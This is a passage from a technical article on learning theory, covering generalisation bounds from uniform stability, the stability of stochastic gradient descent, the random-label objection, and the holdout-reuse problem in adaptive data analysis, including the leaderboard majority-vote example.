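where the expectation is over z′ only. By uniform stability, the gap differs from the average of the gᵢ by at most 2γ.

The predictor inside gᵢ was not trained on zᵢ, so gᵢ averages to zero over the draw of zᵢ when the other examples are held fixed. Replacing any other example zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2γ. Together, these facts imply that the average product of gᵢ and gⱼ is at most 4γ² for i ≠ j. To show this, we can subtract from gᵢ its value after replacing zⱼ, and from gⱼ its value after replacing zᵢ. These subtractions don't change the expected product, because of the zero averages, and each difference is at most 2γ in size.

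The 2002 argument does not use this. Bousquet and colleagues note that it would give the same bound even if the parts of the gᵢ that depend on the other examples were all the same random variable.

Since each gᵢ is at most 1 in absolute value, the mean square of their average is at most 1/n + 4γ². The root mean square of the gap is therefore at most 2γ + √(4γ² + 1/n), without the earlier factor of √n. For the penalised learner, this is 0.042. Chebyshev's inequality, which is Markov's inequality applied to the square, then bounds the gap by 0.042/√0.05 ≈ 0.19 with probability at least 95%. The weakness of this bound is that it grows as 1/√δ. Feldman and Vondrák proved in 2018 that the mean square gap is of order γ² + 1/n, which suggested that a bound with ln(1/δ) should also be linear in γ.

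### From √n to log n

In the formulas that follow, the sign ≲ means "at most a constant times", and losses lie in [0,1]. Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 bound was

|G(S)| ≲ (√γ + 1/√n) · √ln(1/δ).

Feldman and Vondrák's proof adapted a technique from differential privacy. It considers running the algorithm on each of about 1/δ independent samples. If a gap above t has probability δ, at least one of these runs will often have such a gap, so it is enough to bound the average of the largest gap. Picking the run with the largest gap is unstable, so they instead picked a run at random, favouring large gaps. This random choice is stable, and the average gap of a stable procedure is small.

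Feldman and Vondrák later found a simpler way to derive the √γ bound. They bound the gap on the full dataset using the gap on a smaller dataset of size m, for which McDiarmid's inequality gives about γ√m + 1/√m. This sum is smallest when m = 1/γ, where it equals 2√γ. With γ = 0.01, m is 100 and the sum is 0.2.

Their 2019 bound combines this with a second idea. After they subtract its mean, a stable loss function varies less, so they can clip its values to a narrower range and make only a small error. The clipping must preserve both the stability and the zero mean, which is the difficult part of the proof. They then repeat the two steps about log n times, and reach

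|G(S)| ≲ γ · ln n · ln(n/δ) + √( ln(1/δ)/n ).

When γ = 1/√n, this bound shrinks almost as fast as the one for a predictor fixed in advance. It also settled a conjecture by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that the penalised learner's excess risk on convex problems is of order 1/√n with high probability, not just on average. Feldman and Vondrák proved a bound of order ln(n/δ)/√n on this risk.

Bousquet and colleagues gave a much shorter proof that replaced ln(n/δ) with ln(1/δ). The proof bounds the moments ‖G‖ₚ = (E|G|ᵖ)^(1/p). Markov's inequality applied to |G|ᵖ shows that |G| exceeds e·‖G‖ₚ with probability at most e^(−p). Setting p = ln(1/δ) turns a bound on the pth moment into a bound on |G| that fails with probability at most δ.

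They arrange the examples in nested blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to n. In each gᵢ, they first average over the example that shares a block of two with zᵢ, then over the rest of its block of four, and continue until gᵢ depends only on zᵢ. Consider the step that averages over b examples:

- By McDiarmid's inequality, the change in one gᵢ has a pth moment of order γ√(pb).
- Within a block of size b, the changes for different i are independent once the examples outside the block are fixed. Their sum is therefore larger than one change by a factor of only about √(pb), which gives γpb.
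- There are n/b blocks, so the total is of order γpn, whatever b is.

Each step contributes the same amount, and there are about log₂ n steps, or 14 for n = 10,000. After division by n, the bound is

|G(S)| ≲ γ · ln n · ln(1/δ) + √( ln(1/δ)/n ).

The second moment needs no factor of log n, so Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the higher moments could do without it too.

### Removing the last logarithm

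They can. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved in August 2026 that for every p ≥ 2,

‖G‖ₚ ≤ 33pγ + √(2p/n),

and therefore

|G(S)| ≲ γ · ln(1/δ) + √( ln(1/δ)/n ).

The proof starts from the same functions gᵢ but handles all the interactions between examples at once, instead of block by block.

**Double centring** splits gᵢ into ζᵢ, its average when only zᵢ is known, and the remainder hᵢ = gᵢ − ζᵢ. The ζᵢ are independent with mean zero, and they produce the ordinary sampling term √(2p/n). The remainder hᵢ averages to zero both when only zᵢ is known and when everything except zᵢ is known, so it contains only interactions between zᵢ and the other examples.

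Suppose first that each example is a random sign εᵢ, equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Then hᵢ must have the form εᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ depends only on the other signs and has mean zero. Let F be the sum of the hᵢ. If the average of exp(t|F|) stays below a constant for some t of order 1/(nγ), then the pth moment of F is at most of order pnγ, as required. For such a small t, it is enough to bound the average of the product of all the factors 1 + εᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ = 2tqᵢ.

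Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen interpret this average as the expected number of fixed points of a random map from sign vectors to sign vectors. The map uses numbers u₁, …, uₙ drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] and sends x to the vector whose ith sign is positive when uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x). If every aᵢ were zero, the map would send all vectors to the same random vector, so it would have exactly one fixed point. When the aᵢ are small and vary slowly, two vectors are rarely fixed at the same time. Counting the expected pairs of fixed points shows that the expected number of fixed points is below 7 for every n, so no logarithm appears.

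The estimate for signs doesn't apply directly to real examples, because they are not coin flips. We therefore draw an independent copy of each example and let a coin flip decide which of the two enters the sample. The sample has the same distribution as before, but once the pairs are fixed, only the coin flips are random, so the estimate applies. Fixing the pairs partly spoils the double centring. McDiarmid's inequality bounds the resulting error, which is again of order pnγ.

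Together these steps bound the interaction part of the gap by 32pγ. Passing from the gap to the gᵢ adds another 2γ, which gives the constant 33.

### Learners that reach the bound

Every bound must include the term √(ln(1/δ)/n), because even a predictor fixed in advance has a sampling error of that size. It is harder to determine whether γ must be multiplied by ln(1/δ). Liu and Lu showed in 2020 that some uniformly stable learner has a gap of order γ + 1/√n with constant probability, but this leaves open what happens when δ is small.

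A simple quadratic construction almost answers this. Suppose every example carries a fair random sign X = ±1, and let T be the sum of the signs in a training sample of n examples. The learner's loss on an example with sign X is 1/2 − γTX. Replacing one training example changes T by at most 2, so it changes the loss on any example by at most 2γ. The signs average to zero on new data, so the risk is 1/2. They average T/n on the training sample, so the empirical risk is 1/2 − γT²/n and the gap is γT²/n. With probability about e^(−p), |T| reaches the order of √(np), which makes the gap of order γp.

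But a loss in [0,1] requires γ|T| to be at most 1/2. In the rare event that matters, γ|T| is of order γ√(np), which for n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01 equals √p and so exceeds the limit even at p = 1. If we clip the loss to [0,1], the large gap disappears. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (August 2026), by Pahan Dewasurendra, shows that this does not depend on these particular values of n and γ. Clipping begins at p ≈ 1/(γ²n), which is where γp overtakes √(p/n) and the example would start to be useful. Bousquet and colleagues had used similar quadratic functions to show that their moment inequality was nearly sharp, but those functions reach values of order nγ and do not come from a learner with bounded losses.

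Dewasurendra solves this by using rare features. The gap is the strength of the learner's response to a feature multiplied by that feature's imbalance in the training data. In the quadratic example, the imbalance T/n is only about √(p/n), so the response has to be very strong. If the imbalance were a constant such as 1/4, a response of order γp would be enough, which fits within the loss range if p is at most 1/γ.

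A single random sign is almost never positive in as many as 5/8 of the examples in a large sample, so the construction gives each example an enormous number of independent signs as features. The number is chosen so that, with probability of order e^(−p/2), exactly one feature is positive in at least 5/8 of the training examples. The learner does not respond to features well below this level. Just below it, the response rises by at most γ for each replaced example, up to a cap of γp/16. The loss combines the responses by taking a maximum rather than a sum, so replacing one example changes the loss by at most γ, however many features there are.

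One learner combines ramps with p = 16, 64, 256 and so on. Each ramp is at most a quarter as strong as the next, so the smaller ones can't cancel the effect of a larger one. Two more terms in the loss add the ordinary sampling error and cover the case of small p. This gives a single learning problem in which, for every p from 1 up to a constant times n, the gap is at least a constant times min{1, γp + √(p/n)} with probability at least e^(−p). This matches the upper bound at every confidence level in that range.

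The learner is artificial, since with n = 10,000 it needs at least about 10⁶⁸ features. Its existence still proves that no argument using only γ and the range of the loss can remove the factor ln(1/δ). But an analysis of a particular algorithm may give a better bound if it also uses the algorithm's curvature, its randomness or the dimension of its data.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give another matching construction in *Algorithmic Stability I* (November 2026). It covers every p ≥ 1 and every sample size, with the constant 1/256.

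### What the bounds give for 10,000 examples

The table compares the bounds for the penalised learner, with n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Every leading constant is set to 1, so the values illustrate the formulas and are not guarantees.

| Source | Formula | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (γ√n + 1/√n)·√ln(1/δ) | 1.75 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | (√γ + 1/√n)·√ln(1/δ) | 0.19 |
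| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ·ln n·ln(n/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 1.14 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ·ln n·ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.29 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | γ·ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.047 |
| Predictor fixed in advance | √(ln(1/δ)/n) | 0.017 |

The 2018 bound is tighter here than both of its immediate successors, because at this sample size their logarithms increase the bound more than their better dependence on γ reduces it. If γ = 1/√n, the bound of Bousquet and colleagues becomes tighter than the 2018 bound at about 200,000 examples, and Feldman and Vondrák's own 2019 bound does so only at about 17 billion. The 2026 formula gives a value well below all the others and less than three times the value for a fixed predictor.

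The picture changes with the published constants. The tail bound that Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen derive from their moment inequality is

|G(S)| ≤ e · [ 33γ·ln(e²/δ) + √( 2·ln(e²/δ)/n ) ],

which comes to 4.6 in this example. Choosing the best moment for δ = 0.05, which is about p = 3, lowers it to 2.75. Both values exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. The constants in the November paper do not rescue it either: its stability term alone, 84γ·ln(e²/δ), is 4.2.

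With γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the August tail bound equals 457/√n. It falls below 1 at about 209,000 examples and below 0.1 only at about 21 million. With the best choice of p, these sample sizes drop to 76,000 and 7.6 million.

The cruder Chebyshev argument gives a much smaller bound at ordinary confidence levels. It gave a bound of 0.19 for the same learner with all constants included, and with γ = 1/√n the bound falls below 0.1 at about 36,000 examples. The logarithmic bound is smaller only when the permitted failure probability is below about 1 in 50,000.

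So the worst-case gap is known up to a constant factor, but the best explicit constants for the stability term in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 20,000. For a learner with γ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the largest gap that can occur with 5% probability is between about 0.008 and 0.19. Even a fixed rule with a 50% error rate reaches the lower value.

### Gradients, random seeds and excess risk

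*Algorithmic Stability I* extends the logarithm-free bound from numbers to vectors in a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions. The bound's constants do not depend on the dimension. The proof replaces the random map with a single weighted operator that treats all pairs of examples together.

The main use of vectors is for gradients. When a training problem is not convex, an optimiser may stop at a point where the gradient of the empirical risk is small without having found the minimum. The gradient of the population risk at that point could still be large. Suppose that replacing one training example changes the gradient of the loss at any test point by at most γ, and that these gradients have length at most M. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the two gradients is at most

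84γ·ln(e²/δ) + 2·√( V·ln(e²/δ)/n ) + 4M·ln(e²/δ)/n,

where V is the variance of the gradient over new examples. Earlier bounds of this type had an extra factor of log n in the stability term.

The same formula holds for losses in [0,1], with M = 1 and V the variance of the trained predictor's loss. V is at most R(1 − R), where R is the population risk. If a spam filter has a true error of 1%, its loss has a standard deviation of at most 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a filter that guesses, so the main sampling term is about five times smaller. The bound also lets each training position have its own sensitivity, and uses the root mean square of these sensitivities instead of the largest. If 100 of 10,000 positions can change the loss by 0.1 and the rest have no effect, the root mean square is 0.01.

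Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen compare runs of a randomised algorithm on neighbouring datasets with the same random seed, and require the mean square change over seeds to be at most γ². They bound the root mean square gap over seeds, with high probability over the sample. The bound covers algorithms that are unstable for a few seeds, but a user who runs the algorithm once may draw one of those seeds.

The November paper also bounds the excess risk. Suppose each loss changes by at most L per unit of distance and is strongly convex with parameter λ, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as (λ/2) times the squared distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2009 that empirical risk minimisation then has an average excess risk of order L²/(λn), and asked whether the same rate holds with only a factor of ln(1/δ) added. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy came within a factor of log n in 2021. Nguyen-Cung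 and Nguyen prove the bound

R(ŵ) − R(w*) ≤ 1310·L²·ln(e²/δ)/(λn),

where ŵ minimises the empirical risk and w* the population risk. With L = λ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.65, while the assumptions alone already limit the excess risk to 2.

If the gradients at the best parameters hardly vary between examples, the excess risk can fall as fast as 1/n². Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove such rates under additional conditions and show that they are impossible in general. They also give counterexamples to a 2025 theorem of this type by Zhu and colleagues. Its proof wrongly assumed that a condition on the gradient, which rules out poor stationary points, also makes the empirical minimiser unique. There may be many minimisers, and an algorithm can jump between distant ones when a single example changes.

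In practice, optimisers stop before they reach the exact minimum, which adds an error. For a projected subgradient method, which repeatedly steps downhill and moves back into the allowed region, the excess risk after T steps is of order (L²/λ)·(ln(1/δ)/n + 1/√T). By this bound, the optimisation error falls to the size of the statistical error only after about n² steps, or 100 million for n = 10,000.

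## How stable gradient descent is without added noise

Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for penalised learners assumes that the algorithm finds the exact minimiser of its training objective. Neural networks and many other models come instead from an optimiser that takes a limited number of steps, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD starts from some parameter vector w₁. At step t it picks one training example z at random and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss on z fastest:

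wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and ηₜ is the step size. SGD either draws each example independently or shuffles the training set and goes through it in the shuffled order. A pass over the data is n steps.

Classical results bound the population risk of SGD on convex losses only for a single pass, because they require a fresh example at every step. Practitioners usually make many passes. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) covers this case by proving that SGD is uniformly stable, with a stability parameter γ that grows with the sum of its step sizes.

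### Two runs with the same random indices

Let S and S′ be neighbouring datasets that differ only in example j. We run SGD on both from the same starting point, with the same step sizes and the same random sequence of indices. The two runs are identical until index j first comes up. This pairing is called a coupling, and it is valid because γ compares the expected losses of the two runs, which don't depend on how we pair the random draws.

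Suppose that, for every example, the loss is convex in w, changes by at most L per unit of distance, and is s-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most s per unit of distance. Suppose also that no step size exceeds 2/s. Let Dₜ be the distance between the parameter vectors wₜ and w′ₜ.

1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs use the same example. If g and g′ are its gradients at wₜ and w′ₜ, then Dₜ₊₁² = Dₜ² − 2ηₜ⟨g − g′, wₜ − w′ₜ⟩ + ηₜ²‖g − g′‖². For a convex s-smooth loss, the inner product is at least ‖g − g′‖²/s. The distance therefore can't grow when ηₜ ≤ 2/s.
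2. With probability 1/n, the index is j and the runs use different examples. Each gradient has length at most L, so the distance grows by at most 2ηₜL.
3. On average, then, a step adds at most 2ηₜL/n to the distance. After T steps the expected distance is at most (2L/n) · Σηₜ.
4. The loss at any test point changes by at most L times the distance, which gives

γ ≤ (2L²/n) · Σηₜ.

A spam filter trained by logistic regression has loss ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)), with labels y = ±1. If the inputs x have length at most 1, then L = 1 and s = 1/4, so the argument allows any step size up to 8. With n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the step sizes in one pass add up to 100, so γ is at most 0.02 after one pass and 0.2 after ten, regardless of the number of parameters.

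A simple learner attains the bound exactly. Let z be 1 for a tasty papaya and −1 for any other, and let the loss be −zw for a single parameter w. Each step on a tasty papaya raises w by η, and each step on any other lowers it by η. If we replace a tasty papaya with one that isn't, the gap between the two runs' values of w grows by 2η each time that example is drawn, and no other step reduces it. The expected difference in loss after T steps is 2ηT/n, which is the bound with L = 1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, prove a lower bound of the same order for losses with curvature. They add that models in practice do not usually generalise steadily worse as training goes on, so the worst case is not typical.

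Longer training also lowers the training loss. Hardt and colleagues balance the two effects for the average of all the parameter vectors along the run, which has half the γ. If the run starts at distance r from the best parameters, a standard result bounds the optimisation error by r²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2. With L = r = 1 and n = 10,000, the best constant step sizes give:

| Passes | Step size | Optimisation error | Stability term | Bound on excess risk |
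| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0058 | 0.0115 | 0.0058 | 0.0173 |
| 10 | 0.00069 | 0.0076 | 0.0069 | 0.0145 |
| 100 | 0.000071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0142 |

The classical single-pass bound is 0.01, so stability gives nothing better for one pass. What it adds is a guarantee for the other rows.

### What happens without each assumption

The next table gives the bounds for other kinds of loss, with values for ten passes over 10,000 examples and L = 1. The constant step size is 0.01, except in the last row.

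| Loss | Bound on γ | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convex and smooth | 2L²ηT/n | 0.2 |
| Strongly convex and smooth, λ = 0.02 | 2L²/(λn) | 0.01 |
| Convex, not smooth | 4L²(η√T + ηT/n) | 13 |
| Smooth, not convex, steps c/t with c = s = 1 | (1 + 1/(sc))/(n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(sc+1)) · T^(sc/(sc+1)) | 0.089 |

**Strong convexity** pulls the two runs together. When both use the same example and η ≤ 1/s, a step multiplies the distance between them by at most 1 − ηλ. This eventually offsets the occasional steps that push them apart, so the bound holds however long training lasts. A penalty of 0.01‖w‖² makes a convex loss strongly convex with λ = 0.02. The bound is then 0.01, the same value found earlier for the exact minimiser with that penalty. L must now also cover the penalty's gradient, so SGD must keep the parameters in a bounded region. Zhang and colleagues show that the rate 1/(λn) can't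 be improved.

**Without smoothness**, a step can push the runs apart even when they use the same example. Suppose the loss is |w| and the runs are at 0.001 and −0.001. A step of size 0.01 moves them to −0.009 and 0.009, nine times as far apart. The hinge loss of support vector machines has the same kind of kink. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) gave the first stability bounds for this case. Convexity still guarantees that the inner product in line 1 is not negative, so a shared example adds at most 4L²η² to the squared distance. Over T steps this allows a distance of 2Lη√T, which is why the table has an extra term.

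Bassily and colleagues construct losses that reach this rate in high dimension, so the usual step size of order 1/√n gives no useful stability guarantee even for one pass. The classical analysis still guarantees an excess risk of order 1/√n after that pass, because it doesn't need smoothness. Much smaller steps make the stability bound useful again, but many more of them are needed. With L = 1, a region of radius 1 and n = 10,000, taking n² = 100 million steps of size 1/(4n√n) gives an excess risk of at most about 0.04.

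Without convexity, two nearby runs can be on opposite sides of a ridge in the loss and descend to different minima. Smoothness only guarantees that a step on a shared example multiplies the distance between the runs by at most 1 + ηs. With a constant step size η = 0.01 and smoothness s = 1, this bound grows to a factor of about e¹⁰⁰ over one pass of 10,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues prove that exponential growth does occur for some losses.

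Hardt and colleagues avoid it by letting the step size fall like c/t, so that the factors multiply to only about T^(sc). They also use the fact that SGD rarely uses the changed example early in training. In the table's case, the probability that SGD uses it in the first 447 steps is at most 0.0447. If SGD first uses it later, the steps are already small, and the expected difference in loss is at most another 0.0447. This argument fails for gradient descent on the whole training set, because the changed example affects every step. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for that method on non-convex losses.

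Without a limit on the gradient, a single extreme example can move the parameters any distance in one step. This can happen with the squared loss if labels are unbounded. Gradient clipping limits this movement by shortening every gradient above a chosen length.

**The limit on step size** prevents overshooting. On the loss w²/2, which has s = 1, a step size of 3 moves w to −2w, which doubles the distance between the two runs.

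Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of neural networks with the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example. The distance between each pair's parameters grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even at constant step sizes, where the theory allows exponential growth. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. When they put the changed example at the start of each pass instead of the end, an image classifier's parameters diverged considerably more, which supports the idea of a grace period. The bound for non-convex losses is therefore very pessimistic, but it seems to depend on the right quantities.

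### Random examples are not added noise

SGD's randomness determines only which steps use the changed example. For a fixed sequence of indices and a convex smooth loss, replacing example i changes the loss by at most 2L² times the sum of the step sizes for the steps that use it. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, point out that averaging this bound over i recovers the 2015 bound, since each step uses exactly one example. If SGD draws examples independently for one pass, it has about a 37% chance of never using a given example, and it sometimes uses one four or five times.

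This averaging doesn't hide the changed example. When the papaya learner makes one shuffled pass with loss −zw, w rises by η for each tasty papaya and falls by η for each of the others, whatever the order. Replacing one tasty papaya with one that isn't tasty lowers the final w by exactly 2η, or 0.02 when η = 0.01. So γ is only 0.02, but anyone who knows the other papayas can tell from w whether the remaining one was tasty. Noisy gradient descent adds fresh random noise to every update, so neighbouring datasets can lead to the same parameters.

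### Momentum, homogeneous networks and rounding

*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) extends the analysis to momentum, which is closer to the training methods in use. Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running total mₜ = μmₜ₋₁ + gₜ, where μ is below 1 and gₜ is the gradient at step t. Hardt and colleagues had suggested that it might speed up training but harm generalisation. Lei and colleagues find that the harm is limited for smooth, convex, non-negative losses. Momentum worsens their stability bound by a factor of order 1/(1 − μ)^(3/2), or about 32 for μ = 0.9, but with suitable step sizes the excess risk is still of order 1/√n. They don't assume bounded gradients. Attia and Koren had shown earlier that the uniform stability of Nesterov's accelerated method can worsen exponentially with the number of steps. Their result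 concerns the worst dataset, whereas Lei and colleagues average over datasets drawn from the distribution.

For non-convex losses, the main obstacle is the small step size, c/t. Over 100,000 steps, step sizes of 1/t add up to only 12, while step sizes of 1/√t add up to about 630. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) allows the larger steps for certain networks. A network is H-homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a > 0 multiplies its output by a^H. In two-class problems, its decision depends only on the direction of the parameter vector w. A step of size η changes this direction as much as a step of size η‖w‖^(H−2) would if w had length 1. For H = 3, steps of order 1/√t can therefore affect the direction like steps of order 1/t, because the parameters shrink during training.

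The resulting bound is of order T^(m/(m+1))/n, where m is a constant that depends on the problem. It applies to the loss max(0, −y·output), measured after scaling the parameters to length 1. Ma and colleagues also assume that the labels are noisy and that the training loss never falls below half the lowest achievable population loss, so the theorem does not cover networks that fit the noise in their labels.

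Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, drop the assumption of exact arithmetic. They consider convex, smooth losses with bounded gradients, and round every update to a multiple of Δ. Suppose Δ and the step size η are both 0.001, the loss is −zw with z = 1 for tasty papayas and 0 for others, and gradient descent uses all 10,000 papayas at each step. Before rounding, each update is 0.001 times the fraction of papayas that are tasty. If 5,000 are tasty, the update rounds to 0 and w never moves. If 5,001 are tasty, it rounds to 0.001, and after 1,000 steps w has moved by 1. In exact arithmetic, the two runs would differ by only 0.0001 after the same number of steps.

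In general, rounding makes the uniform stability of full gradient descent at least of order T, however large n is. The expected gap is much smaller, at most 2ηL²T/√n when examples take only two values, because datasets so close to a rounding threshold are rare. In this example the gap is at most 0.02. SGD is more stable, with γ of order T/n for a single parameter and T²/n for several. If the computer instead rounds up or down at random, the gap can grow with the number of parameters.

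### Networks that can fit random labels

The main objection to explaining deep learning by uniform stability comes from an experiment. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that many neural networks fit their training set perfectly even after random labels replace the true ones.

If a network does this on 10,000 messages labelled "spam" or "not spam" by coin flips, its training error is 0 but its error on new coin flips is 1/2, so the expected gap is 1/2. Since γ is never smaller than the expected gap, γ is at least 1/2.

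Uniform stability covers every dataset, so the same γ applies when the labels are real. A network trained with the same step sizes for the same number of steps may have a gap of 0.01 on real spam, but no argument based on γ alone can prove a gap below 1/2. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) accepts this objection and concludes that uniform stability can't explain how large deep models generalise.

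*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that networks in practice train for long enough to memorise random labels. An adequate account therefore has to explain why the same long run generalises with real labels and fails with random ones. Random labels may take longer to fit, but that would explain the difference only if training runs were short. In the convex case with L = 1 and n = 10,000, a gap of 1/2 between training and test loss requires step sizes that add up to at least 2,500, so a short run can't produce one.

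### Stability that depends on the data

On-average stability avoids the contradiction because it averages over datasets drawn from the actual distribution. Data with real labels and data with random labels come from different distributions, so an algorithm can be stable on one but not the other. It is hard to bound this kind of stability without measuring the generalisation gap itself.

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, do so using properties of the starting point. For convex smooth losses and steps c/√t, their bound is of order

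√(c·(R(w₁) − R*)) · T^(1/4)/n + cσ√T/n,

where R* is the lowest population risk and σ² limits the variance of the gradients. A run that starts with a low risk has little reason to move, so it is more stable if the gradients are not too noisy. For non-convex losses, the average curvature at the starting point can replace the worst-case s. However, the theorems cover only a single pass, and memorising random labels generally takes several.

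A second approach measures how far the parameters move. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) introduces on-average model stability, which is at most ε if the mean squared distance between A(S) and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), averaged over i, is at most ε². (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) For non-negative s-smooth losses, choosing the free constant in the bound as Lei and colleagues state it gives

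expected gap ≤ sε²/2 + ε·√(2s·E[R_S]).

With s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.105 if the average training loss is 0.5 but only 0.005 if it is 0. The training loss also affects ε. The squared length of a gradient is at most 2s times the loss, so an example that the model already fits well can barely change the parameters. Labels that are easy to learn soon produce small losses and therefore small updates, while random labels keep the losses high for longer. This is the kind of difference needed to answer the objection, although the argument for SGD relies on convexity to stop the runs from moving apart on steps where they use the same example.

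Some results extend to neural networks. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) applies on-average model stability to shallow networks. *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models* (Cayci, 2025) covers wide, deep networks whose parameters stay close to their starting values, trained by a method that rescales each step according to the curvature. Its bounds improve as the networks get wider, but they require the training inputs to be sufficiently distinct in the network's representation. None of these theorems covers an ordinary deep network that trains for many passes at practical step sizes and moves far from its starting point.

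Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker find that analytical stability bounds are vacuous even for small networks, so they compute bounds instead. Their software tracks a region that must contain the final parameters, whichever training example is replaced. This certifies stability around the observed dataset, but the expected generalisation gap depends on other datasets too. They therefore also certify what happens when k examples change at once, giving less weight to the result as k grows. With a typical choice of weights and 95% confidence, extending the bound from the observed dataset to the whole distribution multiplies it by about 3.9.

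The certified bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than other proven bounds, and they don't assume convexity or smoothness. They become infinite if the software can't confine the parameters to a bounded region. In the largest language-model experiments, the bounds cover only the training of a classification layer on top of the model.

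## Why choosing hypotheses after seeing results breaks the usual bounds

The bounds for gradient descent cover a single training run whose settings were chosen without looking at the data. In practice, an analyst often scores a spam filter on a holdout set, changes the filter in response to the score, and scores it again on the same messages. This is adaptive selection, which means choosing the next hypothesis or question based on earlier results from the same data. The usual guarantee holds for the first score but not the second, because the revised filter depends on the holdout data.

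Adaptive selection can mislead an analyst who does nothing that looks like cheating. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, illustrates this with Freedman's paradox. An analyst fits an equation to many variables, drops those that are not statistically significant, and refits the equation to the rest. Even if none of the variables is related to the outcome, some of them wrongly appear significant in the second fit. The analyst ran only two fits, but a different sample would have led to a different set of variables and a different second fit. The usual significance levels don't account for these alternatives.

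### The statistical-query game

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, asked how many adaptive questions a dataset can support. They studied a game between an analyst and a mechanism, an algorithm that holds the data and answers questions about it.

1. The mechanism receives n examples drawn independently from one distribution. The analyst does not see them.
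2. The analyst sends a statistical query, which is a function q that assigns a number in [0,1] to every possible example.
3. The mechanism replies with an estimate of the population mean of q.
4. The analyst uses all the answers so far to choose the next query, and the game continues for k queries.

The mechanism succeeds if all k answers are within α of the true population means. A filter's error rate and the share of messages that contain the word "prize" are both statistical queries. Most standard analyses can run using only the answers to such queries.

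The obvious mechanism answers a query q with its empirical mean on the sample. If the analyst writes down all k queries in advance, about ln(k)/α² examples are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. If the queries depend on earlier answers, the same mechanism can need about k/α² examples, which is no better than using fresh data for every query.

If empirical means are reported with unlimited precision, an analyst needs only two queries to get an answer far from the population mean. The analyst numbers the possible messages 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first query assigns the value (n+1)^(−j) to message j, where n is the sample size. When the analyst multiplies the answer by n and writes it in base n + 1, the jth digit after the point is the number of times message j occurs in the sample, which reveals the whole dataset. The second query assigns 1 to the messages in the sample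 and 0 to all others. Its empirical mean is 1, but its population mean is close to 0 if there are many possible messages. To rule out such attacks, *The Limits of Post-Selection Generalization* (Nissim, Smith and colleagues, 2018) states the k/α² guarantee only for rounded answers.

### The majority-vote attack

Ordinary rounding does not stop an attack that Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe for machine learning competitions. Suppose a competition withholds the labels of n = 10,000 messages and reports the accuracy of every submission on them. To make the overfitting easy to see, let the labels be fair coin flips, so that every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. A contestant then does the following:

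1. Generate k classifiers that label every message by a coin flip.
2. Submit them all and record their holdout accuracies.
3. Reverse every classifier that scored below one half.
4. Submit a final classifier that takes the majority vote of the k classifiers, with a coin flip to break ties.

Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring classifiers instead of reversing them, which wastes about half the submissions. In their version, each classifier is a list of labels for the holdout messages. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) uses random functions instead, so the final classifier can also label new messages.

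For one random classifier, let T be the number of messages it labels correctly minus the number it labels wrongly. T is a sum of n random signs, so it is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation √n, and the average of |T| is √(2n/π). After step 3 every classifier has a holdout accuracy of 1/2 + |T|/(2n), which averages

1/2 + 1/√(2πn).

For n = 10,000 this is 50.4%. The advantage of 0.4 percentage points is pure luck.

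Now consider a single holdout message. Each of the k classifiers labels it correctly with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2πn), independently of the others. The number of correct votes therefore exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn) on average, with a standard deviation of about √k/2. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the probability that the majority is right:

Φ( √(2k/(πn)) ),

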